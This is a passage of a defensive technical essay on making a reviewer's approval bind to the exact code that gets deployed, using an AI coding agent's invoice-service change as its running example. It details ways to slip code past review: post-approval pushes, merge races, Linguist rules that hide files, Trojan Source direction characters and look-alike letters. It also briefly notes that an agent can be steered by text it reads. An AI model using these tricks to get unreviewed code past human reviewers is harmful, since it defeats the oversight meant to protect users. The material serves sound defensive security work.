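# Binding a reviewer's approval to the exact artifact that gets deployed

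## What a reviewer approves and what a machine runs

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before the change takes effect. Review catches mistakes and also has a security purpose. *Deploying Code*, a book chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues that draws on Google's experience, classes it as a form of multi-party authorization because no one can submit a change alone where review is mandatory.

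A reviewer reads source code, the text that programmers write. Production machines, which serve real users, usually run what other programs produce by compiling that text, combining it with code from elsewhere and packaging the result. Cascadian (2026), in *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, shows both forms. One slide has a short function from Bash, a command-line program, with a comment explaining why the programmer frees a piece of memory. Two slides later are the first bytes of the compiled program, which appear on screen as punctuation and stray letters. Nobody could tell by eye that the second came from the first. Spradlin and colleagues consider the cost of taking a compiled program apart to learn what it does prohibitive, even for someone investigating a security incident.

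An approval is a reviewer's recorded statement that a particular change may go ahead. It affects the production machine only through steps that the reviewer does not watch. Binding provides evidence about those steps, so someone else can check that what runs is what the reviewer approved or was derived from it in an approved way.

### From a proposed change to a running process

Suppose a shop has a small web service that lets customers download their invoices. The service's source code is in a repository managed by git, a version control program that keeps every version of the files. An AI agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself, is asked to limit how many invoices one customer can request per minute. The agent edits two files and submits the edits as a proposed change, which GitHub calls a pull request.

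The review site computes the difference between the old files and the new ones (the "diff") and shows only the removed lines, the added lines and a little of the surrounding text. The reviewer reads this, asks for a correction, reads the new version and approves it. The repository stores the agent's last submission as revision C1. A revision is one fixed snapshot of the source repository, which git identifies by its commit hash. The reviewer may have read forty lines, while C1 contains every file in the repository. Approving C1 as a whole makes sense only if earlier reviews covered the rest. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for securing the steps between source code and user, the claims that result from adopting its source controls apply only from the revision at which a project adopts them.

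The merge then adds the change to the main branch, the line of history from which the team releases. In the simplest case, the main branch moves forward to C1.

The merge triggers an automated build system, such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build, which starts a clean environment, fetches a revision and runs the commands in the project's build script. The alternative is for an engineer to build on a laptop. Spradlin and colleagues describe how this goes wrong without malice when the engineer forgets that the local copy contains edits nobody else has seen.

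Besides C1, the build needs a compiler, a library for handling web requests, and a base image with a stripped-down operating system. SLSA calls these dependencies, meaning artifacts that go into a build but are not its source. If the build bundles a web library that has a security hole, the invoice service has the hole too, even though no line of C1 is at fault. The broader term "build input" covers anything that affects the build's output, including tools, scripts, settings and the environment.

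The build produces an artifact, the file or image that the team will deploy. Here it is a container image, a package that holds the service and nearly everything it needs to run, and its digest is D1. The build system uploads the image under the name "invoices:1.4" to a registry, a server that stores artifacts and supplies them on request. Deployment then assigns the artifact to an environment. A production server downloads the image, reads its configuration (such as the database address and a switch for debugging output) and starts a process, which is the program executing in memory. Customers use this process, which is several steps removed from the diff the reviewer read.

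### Digests and signatures

The name "invoices:1.4" is a tag, and a registry can point a tag to a different image. Kubernetes is a system for running containers across many machines. Its documentation warns that after such a change, a cluster may run a mixture of old and new code, and says that using the digest instead prevents this.

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's bytes, so that any change to the bytes changes the value. Adding one space to the invoice service's configuration file gives it a completely different digest. Git's commit identifiers work the same way, and Spradlin and colleagues note that these identifiers protect the integrity of the entire source tree. C1 and D1 can therefore identify exact contents, which a branch name or a tag cannot do. This depends on the hash function. With the older function MD5, an attacker can craft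 a malicious file with the same digest as a harmless one, so SLSA recommends functions such as SHA-256.

A digest doesn't show where an artifact came from. Google's database of build records, for example, held millions of entries for the digest of the empty file, because many unrelated builds had output one. Nobody can calculate from C1 and D1 that D1 came from C1. To connect them, someone has to repeat the build and compare the results, which is the method the Reproducible Builds project promotes, or rely on provenance, the build system's record of how it made the artifact.

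A digital signature lets someone vouch for an artifact. The signer uses a private key to compute a value, the signature, from the artifact's digest. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. Suppose the build system signs D1 and the production server has the public key. If someone replaces the image in the registry but keeps the old signature, verification fails and the server can refuse to start the new image.

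### The gap between checking and using

MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, describes the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a program checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between and make the check worthless. In one example, a program with full administrator rights opens files on behalf of ordinary users. It checks whether the user may write to the named file, then opens the file of that name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a protected one, so the program writes to the protected file after checking only the original. MITRE also lists a real flaw that let attackers install untrusted browser add-ons by replacing a file after the browser had verified it and before it ran.

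In both cases, the check and the use referred to the same name, but what it referred to changed in between. The path to production has similar gaps between check and use, and they last hours or days. A scanner examines "invoices:1.4" at noon, and a server downloads "invoices:1.4" an hour later. A reviewer approves a proposed change on Monday, and someone merges it on Wednesday.

Shortening the interval between check and use makes an attack harder but, as MITRE points out, does not remove the weakness. Comparing digests is more effective, because if the scanner checks D1 and the server accepts only D1, a substitution in between makes the download fail. But this works only when the check and the use involve the same bytes. The reviewer checked C1 and the server uses D1, so comparing digests cannot connect the approval to what runs. That requires a way to account for the transformation from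 C1 to D1.

### What has to hold

For the reviewer's approval to say anything about the process on the server, four things must be true together:

1. A reviewer approved the source revision.
2. Someone approved the other build inputs, or there are grounds to trust them.
3. The artifact is the output of building exactly these inputs.
4. The running program is that artifact, with approved configuration.

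Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The agent might push another edit after the approval, so the team builds a revision, C2, that nobody read. Or the build might use C1 as approved but pull in a version of the web library that somebody tampered with the night before. The third condition failed at SolarWinds, a software vendor. According to SLSA, attackers compromised the build platform and installed an implant that injected malicious behavior during each build. Reading the source more carefully would not have exposed the implant, because it was not in the source.

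Configuration is easy to forget, but a bad configuration can make a service misbehave even when the artifact is correct. If the image D1 is started with debugging on, the invoice service may write customers' details to its logs. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of a production frontend configured to use a test version of its backend. They also observe that engineers who would never ship a program from locally edited source might deploy an unreviewed configuration change without hesitation.

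Google enforces something close to all four. Its *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check that runs when anyone deploys software on Borg, the system that schedules jobs across Google's machines. By default, a job may run only if Google can trace its container image back to human-readable source, if the code came from a defined location in the source repository, and if the configuration went through the same review and submission as code. According to the document, submission to that repository "generally implies" a code review.

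Google makes its largest concession on the second condition. When its engineers import outside code, they check that the change is appropriate, for instance that it is the latest version, but often nobody applies Google's own review controls to every change the external developers made. Google relies on trust here even though it has a single main repository and its own build system, and a small team with a hundred open-source libraries will too. Both must also trust their build tools. The compiler is itself the output of an earlier build, and a compromised one can insert code that appears in no source file.

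### What a signature on the artifact leaves open

Many deployment setups check only the image's signature. If the invoice company's production server accepts any image with a valid signature from the company's key, it could run an image that no reviewer approved.

An engineer may have started a build from an experimental branch. The build system signs everything it builds, so the signature is valid even though the first condition fails. The build may have started from C1 but included the tampered library, which breaks the second condition. Or an implant may have altered the program during compilation, before the signing step, so that the signature covers the altered bytes. A thief with a copy of the key can sign a program without running a build at all. Spradlin and colleagues describe how an attacker could steal the key by submitting a build script that copies it out while running inside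 the build system.

In all these cases the server performs its check correctly. The signature establishes only that the holder of a key signed certain bytes, so it doesn't help with the first three conditions, which concern what happened before those bytes existed. It helps with the fourth because the server can tell that nobody has altered the image since it was signed. But the signature doesn't cover configuration, and it remains valid for last year's release with a known vulnerability.

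With plain signing, a company can decide what its signature means. If its build system accepts only approved revisions, fetches only vetted dependencies and keeps the key to itself, a valid signature implies all three conditions. This may be a sensible choice for a small team, but the evidence lies in how the build system is set up, which the server cannot check. According to SLSA, a bare signature conveys a single bit, whose meaning the signer and verifier have to agree on beforehand. SLSA also calls access settings that leave only one path from source to release "almost impossible to get right and keep right", because people end up with permissions they should not have and a system that is sound today may not stay so.

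### Who or what causes a mismatch

An outsider can do it by breaking into infrastructure. For example, an attacker compromised the server hosting the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious commits. An insider already has access. SLSA's example is a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap who pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor. A compromised account or credential is an intermediate case, because it lets someone else act as a legitimate user. In the attack on Codecov, a company that makes testing tools, the attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious artifact directly to where customers downloaded it, without having to touch the source or the build.

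The mismatch is often accidental. An engineer who forgets about local edits can cause the same problem as a saboteur, and Spradlin and colleagues deliberately give the two equal weight. But the cause affects how strong the evidence must be. An unsigned build record will expose an honest engineer's mistake, because the engineer has no reason to falsify it. It offers very little protection against an attacker, and SLSA describes its lowest build level, which accepts such records, as trivial to bypass or forge.

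An AI agent can fall under any of these cases, since it may make an error, act against its instructions, or be steered by someone else. SLSA's entries on robot accounts fit it fairly well. In one, a person who controls both a robot account and a personal account with review rights can write a change with the first and approve it with the second. For the invoice service, if the person who gave the agent its task is also the only reviewer, one person has decided everything. SLSA suggests barring robots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews.

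It also lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review, provided no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. That condition works well for a script that copies files from one repository to another but poorly for an AI agent, because text the agent reads, such as a bug report from a stranger, can change what it writes even when its own code stays the same.

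### Approval is not correctness

Suppose all four conditions hold for the invoice service, with evidence for each, but the agent's new limit counts requests per network address instead of per customer, and the reviewer doesn't notice. Customers who share an office address can then lock each other out, while an attacker with many addresses can avoid the limit. Every binding check still passes, and the flawed code reaches production, because it is the code the reviewer approved.

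The evidence would look the same if the reviewer had approved the change without reading it. SLSA lists blind approval and cleverly disguised changes that deceive the reviewer as threats, but does not currently address either. Spradlin and colleagues say the reviewer must understand the details of a change and its implications for the system, or ask the author for clarification.

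## Changes between approval and merge

In the simplest merge, the main branch moves forward to C1, the revision the reviewer approved. This works only if main has not changed since the agent began its work. If a colleague has merged something since then, the review site has to combine the two histories, which creates a new revision with its own commit hash. Many teams also use squash merges, which replace a proposed change's commits with a single new commit on main. In both cases, the build starts from a revision that did not exist when the reviewer approved the change. Whether the approval covers that revision depends on what the approval refers to, and review sites handle this differently.

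### What an approval refers to

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, analyzed GitHub's approval records at Bashi AI, a London startup where three engineers merged 786 pull requests in twelve weeks, most of them prepared with coding agents. Each record contains an account, a revision, a state and a time. The revision is the branch's newest commit, or head, at the time of the review. GitHub still counts the approval after the head changes, unless the team has turned on a setting that dismisses it. The Open Source Security Foundation recommends doing so in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, because a developer could otherwise push different code after the reviewer approves.

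GitLab, a competing site that calls pull requests merge requests, decides whether to reset approvals by comparing diffs. After each push, it computes a patch-id, a fingerprint of the diff, and compares it with the previous one, according to its *Edit merge request approval settings*. Approvals can therefore survive a rebase, which replays the branch's commits on top of a newer main, even though every replayed commit has a new hash.

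GitLab's *Adding approvals via our API could raise a race condition* describes a problem found by a customer who wanted a tool to approve merge requests automatically. The approval command available at the time specified only the merge request. The customer had expected it to require the commit as well, since someone could change the code after the tool finished its review but before it sent the approval.

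An approval does not include the reviewer's comments. One engineer at Bashi approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub stored both as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, which is a different kind of review from an approval.

### Edits after the review

The most direct mismatch is a push after approval. The reviewer approves C1, the author adds C2, and the merge takes C2. In Bashi's first ten weeks, when administrators could still merge past the rules, 22 of 391 merges had an approval only for an earlier revision (another 264 had no approval from anyone but the author). Dismissing approvals on every push prevents this mismatch. GitHub recommends protecting branches with rulesets, and in July 2026 it added a ruleset option to choose which people, teams and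 apps may dismiss reviews (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026).

An approval of the newest revision does not cover the commits that led up to it. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* (version 1.1 draft) gives the example of a pull request with a harmful commit followed by one that undoes it. The reviewer sees only the overall diff, which looks fine, but the harmful revision is still in the history and someone could build from it. The mitigation is to accept only the revision the reviewer saw.

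### What GitHub changed in June 2023

Dismissing approvals on every push still left three ways for unapproved code to reach a protected branch. GitHub closed them together in June 2023.

Developers could once use a merge commit to add unreviewed code to a protected branch on GitHub. A merge commit records two parent revisions and a complete set of files. Git does not require those files to match the result of an automatic merge, since people sometimes have to resolve conflicts by hand. A developer could therefore make a merge commit locally, include lines that were in neither parent, and push it to the protected branch. GitHub accepted the commit as long as the parents were right. GitHub now rejects a locally made merge unless its contents exactly match the merge it would make itself.

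Another involved the merge base, the closest common ancestor of the proposed branch and the branch it will join. The reviewer sees the diff from the merge base to the head, so that diff can change while the head stays the same. Suppose the agent builds its change on top of a colleague's unfinished branch, and the reviewer approves the difference between the two. Someone then redirects the pull request to main. The merge base moves back to the point where the colleague's work began, so the merge brings in the colleague's unreviewed lines too. The head is still C1, so a rule that reacts only to pushes isn't triggered. GitHub now marks approvals as stale when the merge base changes, though usually not when the change brings in nothing new.

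GitHub also used to combine approvals from separate pull requests if their branches pointed to the same commit and had the same target. A team that required two approvals could therefore merge with only one on each of two pull requests. The code was identical, but a reviewer on one pull request might never see an objection on the other. GitHub now counts an approval only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

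The merge-base rule annoyed users. Bazarova's *Understanding the cause and resolution of the "The merge-base changed after approval" GitHub message*, a help page from the software vendor Gearset, describes teams that approve several pull requests, merge one, and find that the approvals on all the others have lapsed. In a GitHub user discussion, *Can not merge pull requests after approval*, one team got past the message by turning off the dismissal of stale approvals altogether, which also removed its protection against changes pushed after approval. Under GitHub's definition, a merge into main should not move the merge base of a branch that nobody has changed, so some of these dismissals may have been errors.

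### Approvals from another context

An approval can also be genuine but come from a repository with different rules. In an example from SLSA's 1.1 draft, an attacker copies a repository, gets a colluding colleague to approve a change in the copy, and then merges the change into the original. The colleague has no authority to approve changes to the original, so the merge needs its own review there.

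Code can also change after approval without bad intent when developers stack pull requests, basing each one on the branch of the one below. On 14 October 2026, an engineer at Bashi approved a stack of eight. An agent then merged the upper seven downward, one after another, and each merge changed the head of the next pull request. As a result, six of the approvals were for revisions that were no longer current when their pull requests were merged. GitHub did not dismiss these approvals, because Bashi's protection rules covered only main and the production branch. They still look valid in the history. GitHub did dismiss the old approval on the bottom pull request, which carried the combined change into main, and the engineer then approved all 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. Manji points out that the record cannot show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the individual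 pull requests.

### When the merge comes before the dismissal

In *Approved merge request can introduce extra unverified changes without requiring a re-approve*, zzyzxd (2022) found that GitLab took about five to ten seconds to remove old approvals after a push. The merge button still worked during that time, so GitLab could merge a commit that nobody had approved.

*Race condition in remove_approvals_with_new_commit allows merge before approvals are removed*, a GitLab user's report about version 18.0, describes the same defect with automated commands. Most attempts to merge before the approvals were removed failed, but a few succeeded, which suggests that GitLab removes approvals in a background job that a merge can overtake. The user says the feature works correctly at human speed, when there is a natural delay between push and merge. This is only partly reassuring, because in 2022 the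 merge came from a person clicking a button. The user suggests that GitLab could invalidate the approvals before the push returns, refuse a merge while a change to the approvals is pending, or hold the merge until the background jobs have finished.

Rechecking the head just before the merge does not guarantee that the approved commit is the one merged. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyzes a program that has approved one head and has to merge it. However often the program reads the current head, someone can move it after the last reading. If the program then merges, it may merge the wrong commit. If it gives up or keeps reading, the approved work is never merged. With only these options, no strategy can both rule out merging the wrong commit and guarantee that the approved one is merged.

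The solution is to check the head and merge it in one atomic operation, which nothing else can interrupt. The program sends the approved commit's hash with the merge command, and GitHub merges only if the head still matches. Santos-Grueiro tested this by deliberately moving the head. GitHub merged the moved head in all 25 trials without the hash and in none of the trials with it. All 25 merges of the approved head with the hash succeeded. These runs were staged, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. GitHub's own programming interface accepts the hash. GitHub also has a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools, but the version Santos-Grueiro tested had no equivalent option. In a controlled run through that server, GitHub merged a different commit from the approved one.

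The hash alone would not have fixed GitLab's problem, because a developer could push C2, ask for a merge of exactly C2, and succeed while the approval of C1 still counted. The site has to check the approval in the same atomic step as the merge, and merge C2 only if there is a valid approval specifically for C2. How quickly a background job clears the approval of C1 then matters much less.

Similar timing errors can also damage the records. GitLab's *Race condition causes commits to be silently dropped during rapid push-and-merge operations* describes merges that succeeded but left out the commit the developer had just pushed. In GitLab's *Merge Request approval lost if approved too quickly after commit*, valid approvals disappeared when a script approved too soon after a commit. Atlassian's *Able to unapprove Pull Request mid-merge* reports that a reviewer on the review site Bitbucket could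 withdraw an approval while the merge was running. The merge still completed, leaving the pull request with no approvals. An administrator who later finds such a merge has to work out whether someone bypassed the review or the record is wrong.

### Approved changes that conflict in meaning

An atomic merge of exactly the approved head can still put unreviewed behavior on main. Suppose main is at revision M0, where the invoice service's load_invoice function checks that an invoice belongs to the logged-in customer before returning it.

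An engineer moves this check out of load_invoice and into the download page, the only page that uses the function. The reviewer confirms that the download page still refuses other people's invoices, and approves. In the same week an agent, also starting from M0, adds a page that emails an invoice to the customer. The new page calls load_invoice and relies on the check inside it. Another reviewer finds the check in load_invoice and approves this change.

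The two changes edit different files, so git merges them without reporting a conflict. On the merged main, the email page will send any customer any invoice whose number they enter. The fault arises only when the changes are combined, so each reviewer was right about the code as it stood, but nobody reviewed the two changes together.

None of the safeguards described so far would have stopped this. Nobody pushed anything after the approvals, and both heads match their approved hashes. The email branch still starts at M0, so its merge base has not moved. The merge commit is exactly what the review site would produce.

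### Merge queues

A merge queue tests the combined code before it reaches main. When an approved change joins the queue, the review site creates a temporary revision that combines main, the changes ahead in the queue and the new change, then runs the required tests on it. If the tests pass, the site advances main. If they fail, it removes the change from the queue, and the author has to fix it.

In the invoice service, the merge queue catches the fault only if the agent wrote a test that tries to email somebody else's invoice. That test passes on the agent's own branch, where load_invoice still makes the check, but fails on the combined revision, so the queue rejects the change. A merge queue tests the merged code, but nobody has approved that code as a whole.

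The queue also produces the merged code, so an error in the queue can change what reaches main. GitHub (2026) reported such an error on 23 April, affecting squash merges in which the queue had grouped several pull requests. Later merges reverted changes from earlier ones. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) gives the period as 16:05 to 20:43 UTC. If one of the reverted changes had fixed a security hole, the hole would have reopened even though every approval was valid. The rule of June 2023 did not help, because it compares a developer's merge with GitHub's own and treats GitHub's as correct.

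To catch an error like this, a team needs a record that lets someone else redo the merge. *Claim Plane* (2026), a design for coding agents that work in parallel, includes such a record. The system freezes each agent's work, stores the change as a patch with a digest, tests the frozen copy, and then applies the same patch bytes. The record identifies the starting files, the patches, the resulting files and the final commit, so anyone could reapply the patches and check whether main contains what it should.

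### What reviewing the merged code would cost

A reviewer could approve the merged result. In the invoice example, the second reviewer would look at load_invoice again after the engineer's change had gone in, and would have a fair chance of noticing that the check was gone. But this approval lasts only until the next merge to main. If ten changes are waiting and each merge cancels the approvals on the rest, the team needs 55 approvals instead of 10. Repeating each review only when the change reaches the front of the queue reduces the total to 19, but nothing else can merge during a repeated review. At an hour per review, that allows about forty merges in a forty-hour week, but Bashi was merging almost 129 a week by October.

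A milder rule cancels an approval only when the head changes. According to Bashi's records, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals under this rule at one small company in less than three weeks, affecting 84 of 332 pull requests. The only cause of 29 dismissals was a commit that brought the branch up to date with main. Another 51 came after someone rebased or otherwise rewrote the branch, and the remaining 26 came after someone added new commits on top. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before they merged.

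That doesn't make the dismissals pointless, because a renewed approval doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the change. One engineer told Manji that reapproving an unchanged diff after an update took "close to zero effort". Agents also submitted many of Bashi's approvals through the technical lead's account, so the figures count approvals, not the time people spent reading.

GitLab's patch-id can save some of this effort. It would probably have kept most of the approvals that lapsed because of a simple update, and some of those that lapsed after a rebase. But it would also let the invoice fault through. When the agent's branch takes in the engineer's change, the diff for the email page stays the same, so the approval stands even though a second review would have been useful.

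### SLSA's source track

SLSA's position on requiring fresh approval changed across versions and drafts. SLSA 1.0 did not address threats to source code. An early draft, SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, recommended canceling approvals whenever the proposed change is modified, but left open how to handle the lost productivity and whether this needed its own level. The 1.1 draft kept this as a recommendation, not a requirement, because the lost productivity was "considered too great to outweigh the security benefit". According to the draft, code review was already too burdensome for most projects, and the question could wait until review tools improved.

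Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced that November, has a source track with four levels. SLSA's *Source* defines them as follows:

- Level 1: The project keeps its source in a version control system, so that there are distinct revisions to refer to.
- Level 2: The history of each branch is continuous and permanent. For every new revision, the hosting platform issues an attestation of who made the change, when, and which controls were in force.
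- Level 3: The platform continuously enforces the organization's own rules on the branches it has chosen to protect. If someone switches a rule off and adds revisions, the project has to start its claim to that rule again from a later revision.
- Level 4: Two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in.

A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized. The author can be one of the two required trusted people. If the author is not trusted, two reviewers must be trusted.

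Level 4 reverses the 1.1 draft's position. The approval must apply to the final revision submitted, so any change made during the review also needs review. The approval holds only for its own context, such as one repository and branch, which rules out approvals imported from a copy of the repository. Well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch, are an exception. The platform must also show reviewers clearly the result of accepting the change, which a diff may fail to do.

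On a plain reading, the faulty invoice service still satisfies Level 4. Two trusted persons agreed to each change, and neither change was altered after they saw it. The final-revision rule covers edits to the proposal but not other people's edits to main. The format in which platforms announce a revision's level only permits values up to Level 3, so a user who cares about two-party review has to look for other evidence of it.

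Some people still objected to the burden of two-party review when the later version was drafted. In a report on their work on the draft, three contributors to SLSA call the requirement controversial and say the project had postponed it for lack of agreement. They brought it back because it is the strongest control against many of the ways to tamper with source code, and made it the top level because small projects may find it very hard to adopt. A project with a single maintainer can therefore reach Level 3 without anyone reviewing what that maintainer merges. To reduce the burden, the contributors suggest that reviewers focus on security and ignore details such as variable names.

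## Code that reviewers cannot read or are not shown

Even if GitHub dismisses every outdated approval and merges exactly C1, the revision the reviewer approved, C1 may contain bytes the reviewer could not understand or files the review site did not display. The commit hash covers those too. Under SLSA's Level 4, platforms should show reviewers clearly what accepting a change will do, but this is difficult for some kinds of file, and for others the usual tools hide the change.

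### Files that programs write

Many files in a repository come from a program. A minifier, for instance, shortens JavaScript so that browsers can download it faster. It removes comments and line breaks and replaces long names with single letters. The invoice service might use this function to decide whether someone can download an invoice:

```
function canDownload(user, invoice) {
  // Only the customer we billed may download.
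  if (invoice.customerId !== user.id) {
    return false;
  }
  return invoice.status === "issued";
}
```

After minification it could look like this:

```
function canDownload(n,t){return t.customerId===n.id&&"issued"===t.status}
```

With a little effort, a reviewer can confirm that both versions do the same thing, and would probably notice if someone had replaced `&&` (and) with `||` (or), which would let any user download any issued invoice. But websites rarely deliver one function by itself. A bundler first joins the site's own files with the libraries they use, and the minifier then compresses the result into a few lines. When the agent edits one function and rebuilds the bundle, the diff may show one line of 300,000 characters replacing another, and a reviewer is very unlikely to notice two wrong characters in it.

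Teams often keep a source map next to the minified file. The map links each position in the minified file to its position in the original source, and it may include a copy of the original text. The browser's debugging tools use it to display readable code. However, the browser runs the minified file and never checks that the original would produce it, so the source map is only a claim by whoever supplied the files. If someone replaces `&&` with `||` in the minified file and leaves the map alone, the debugger will still display the original function with its correct check.

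Compiled programs are even harder to review because Git reports only that a binary file has changed. This helped the attackers behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression library xz hide part of it in binary test files.

Reviewers tend to skip generated parsers and lock files, which people can read in principle, because they are long and repetitive. A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of text, such as a search query, and a parser generator writes one from a short description called a grammar. A package manager writes a lock file to list the exact version of every dependency and usually its digest. Changing a single line in a lock file can make the build download a different package.

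### What review sites hide by default

Review sites encourage this skipping. GitLab collapses files that are "unlikely to need a review" to load diffs faster and help reviewers focus, according to its *Collapse diffs of generated files in merge requests*. Forgejo, another site for hosting repositories, hides minified JavaScript and various lock files by default, according to its *Programming language detection*. thoughtbot's *Automatically Collapse Generated Files in GitHub Diffs* shows that GitHub displays a collapsed file's name and the reviewer has to click to load its diff. GitHub stores the same approval whether or not the reviewer clicked.

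GitHub uses a program called Linguist to decide which files to hide. RubyDoc.info's *Class: Linguist::Generated* reproduces its rules, which rely on file names, line lengths and telltale comments. Linguist never runs a generator to see whether a file really came from it. Some of the rules are easy to satisfy by accident or on purpose:

- A JavaScript or CSS file counts as minified if its lines average more than 110 characters. In a handwritten file with fifty lines of forty characters, one added comment of 4,000 characters is enough.
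- A JavaScript or CSS file counts as generated if one of its last two lines refers to a source map. The map doesn't have to exist.
- A JavaScript file counts as a generated parser if a comment near the top contains "Generated by PEG.js", the name of a parser generator.
- Any file in a folder called node_modules counts as generated, whatever it contains.

The list also includes gradlew and mvnw, which Linguist recognizes by name alone. These scripts start the build of many Java projects, so a hidden change to one of them could run on the build machine.

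GitHub documents a `.gitattributes` setting that lets a project mark more files as generated or unmark files that Linguist would otherwise hide. This is useful for a team that wants to see its bundles. But `.gitattributes` is part of the repository, so a proposed change can edit it, and one merged line can hide later changes to a whole folder. Reviewers should treat edits to that file as they would changes to the branch protection rules.

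Programmers have different preferences about whether to hide lock files. In *Syntax highlighting for deno.lock*, a contributor to Linguist asked users of the JavaScript runtime Deno what they wanted. According to the post, GitHub hides Rust's Cargo.lock but shows yarn.lock, which belongs to a JavaScript package manager, because some communities think people should review lock files. Linguist's current rules hide deno.lock. A reviewer who works in several languages can easily assume that a change has no lock file when the file is only hidden.

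### When the screen and the bytes disagree

Even a diff shown in full can mislead a reviewer. Unicode, the standard that defines most text characters, includes invisible characters that control the direction in which text is displayed, because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. Compilers generally ignore these instructions and read the characters in the order the file stores them, which can differ from the order on screen.

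In *Trojan Source*, first released in 2021, Boucher and Anderson showed how to exploit the difference. Programming languages usually reject stray control characters in code but allow almost anything in comments and strings (quoted text). An attacker can place direction characters there so that the reordered line still looks like valid code. The following lines adapt one of the paper's examples to the invoice service. RLO makes the text after it run from right to left, LRI starts a left-to-right block, and PDI ends that block.

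```
/*<RLO> } <LRI>if (isOwner)<PDI> <LRI> begin owner check */
sendInvoice();
/* end owner check <RLO> { <LRI>*/
```

On the screen this becomes:

```
/* begin owner check */ if (isOwner) {
sendInvoice();
/* end owner check */ }
```

The reviewer sees code that sends an invoice only to its owner. The compiler treats the first and last lines entirely as comments, so the program sends the invoice to anyone. The braces change direction because Unicode mirrors them in right-to-left text.

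The paper describes two more techniques. The first hides a working "return" command in what looks like a comment, so that a function stops early. In a Python example, a function that should take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100 leaves the balance unchanged. The second puts what looks like a comment inside a string, so that a comparison between two apparently equal strings fails. Boucher and Anderson got at least one technique to work in each of twelve languages. In October 2021 they also tested how editors and review sites displayed the attacks. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all showed the deceptive version without warning in Chrome, Firefox and Edge.

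Hardly anyone seems to have been using the method at the time. GitHub searched more than a billion commits from that year for suspicious direction characters and got 7,444 results, 98.8% of which were harmless. The rest included a test case for a security tool and some deliberately obscured JavaScript.

#### Look-alike and invisible characters

Code can look different to a reviewer than to a compiler even without direction characters. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), the Unicode Consortium's standard on the subject, gives an example in C that appears to set every number in a table to zero. It clears only the diagonal, because the inner loop counts with a Cyrillic "і" while the line that clears the numbers uses a Latin "i". In another example, a comment line ends with a character that the editor treats as a line break but the compiler doesn't. The compiler therefore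 treats the safety check on the next line as part of the comment, and the check never runs.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, learned about look-alike letters from a contributor who replaced one letter in a web address with an identical-looking one as part of a large cleanup. According to curl's *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025), no reviewer or automated test noticed the replacement. GitHub's diff marked the line as changed, but the old and new letters looked the same, so a reviewer could not see what was different. An address altered this way can lead to someone else's server.

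Attackers have since hidden code in invisible characters. In *Glassworm Is Back*, Makari (2026) found at least 151 GitHub repositories with malicious code in what looked like an empty string. A short, visible decoder next to the string turns the characters back into a program and runs it. The attackers surrounded this code with plausible edits, such as small bug fixes and version updates. Makari, whose employer Aikido sells detection of such attacks, suspects that they used AI to write so many. He also thinks they may have forced altered versions of old commits into the repositories, in which case no one would have reviewed them. The campaign is good evidence that attackers hide code this way, but weaker evidence that the hidden code gets past a careful reviewer, who could still see the decoder.

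#### What editors, code hosts and compilers do about it

GitHub began to flag files with direction characters in October 2021, according to its *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021). Bitbucket now displays the characters' code numbers, and GitLab highlights both direction characters and possible look-alikes, according to Boucher and Anderson. The editor Visual Studio Code also highlights both by default.

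In May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a warning for hidden text in general, noting that AI systems in particular may interpret such text differently from how it appears to a person. GitHub advises users to open the file in an editor that highlights the characters. The warning did not help with curl's web address, because the false letter was visible. curl reports that Gitea, another review site, flagged the letter, and that GitHub promised a fix on the day the article appeared.

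Compiler makers disagreed about whether compilers should check for unescaped direction characters. The Rust compiler now stops with an error when it finds them, and GCC, a compiler for C and other languages, gives a warning. LLVM's developers put the check in a separate tool to avoid slowing down compilation. The Java team said it was an issue for code editors. Boucher and Anderson prefer the check in compilers because it protects everyone who builds the code, whichever editor or review site they use.

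An automated test that blocks the merge is stronger than a warning, which depends on a reviewer noticing it and knowing what to do. curl now runs such a test on every file in its repository, apart from a few exempt ones. The test fails if it finds a non-ASCII character (anything beyond basic English letters, digits and punctuation) outside a small allowed set. To make this possible, the maintainers rewrote their test files to spell out special characters in plain codes.

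This is an easy solution for a project whose code is in English, but it works poorly for programmers who write comments in Hebrew or name their variables in Russian. Leroy and Davis also point out that banning direction characters isn't enough, because ordinary Hebrew letters can reorder a line without them. They recommend that editors lay out each line according to the structure of the programming language, so that text from a comment can't appear in the code around it. They also suggest a tool that removes misleading direction characters and inserts correct ones. If a project requires all code to pass through this tool, the code looks right even on a review site that doesn't lay out lines this way.

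### Regenerating a file and comparing

A reviewer can see every character of a minified bundle or a generated parser and still be unable to follow it, so highlighting characters doesn't help. The team can instead review the inputs these files were generated from and have a machine confirm that the files match what those inputs produce.

Suppose customers can search their invoices with queries such as "status:paid". A sixty-line grammar defines the queries, and PEG.js turns it into parser.js, which has 2,000 lines. The team keeps both files in the repository. Someone asks the agent to add date ranges, so it adds three lines to the grammar and runs PEG.js, which changes 340 lines of the parser. GitHub hides those 340 lines. The team can deal with them as follows:

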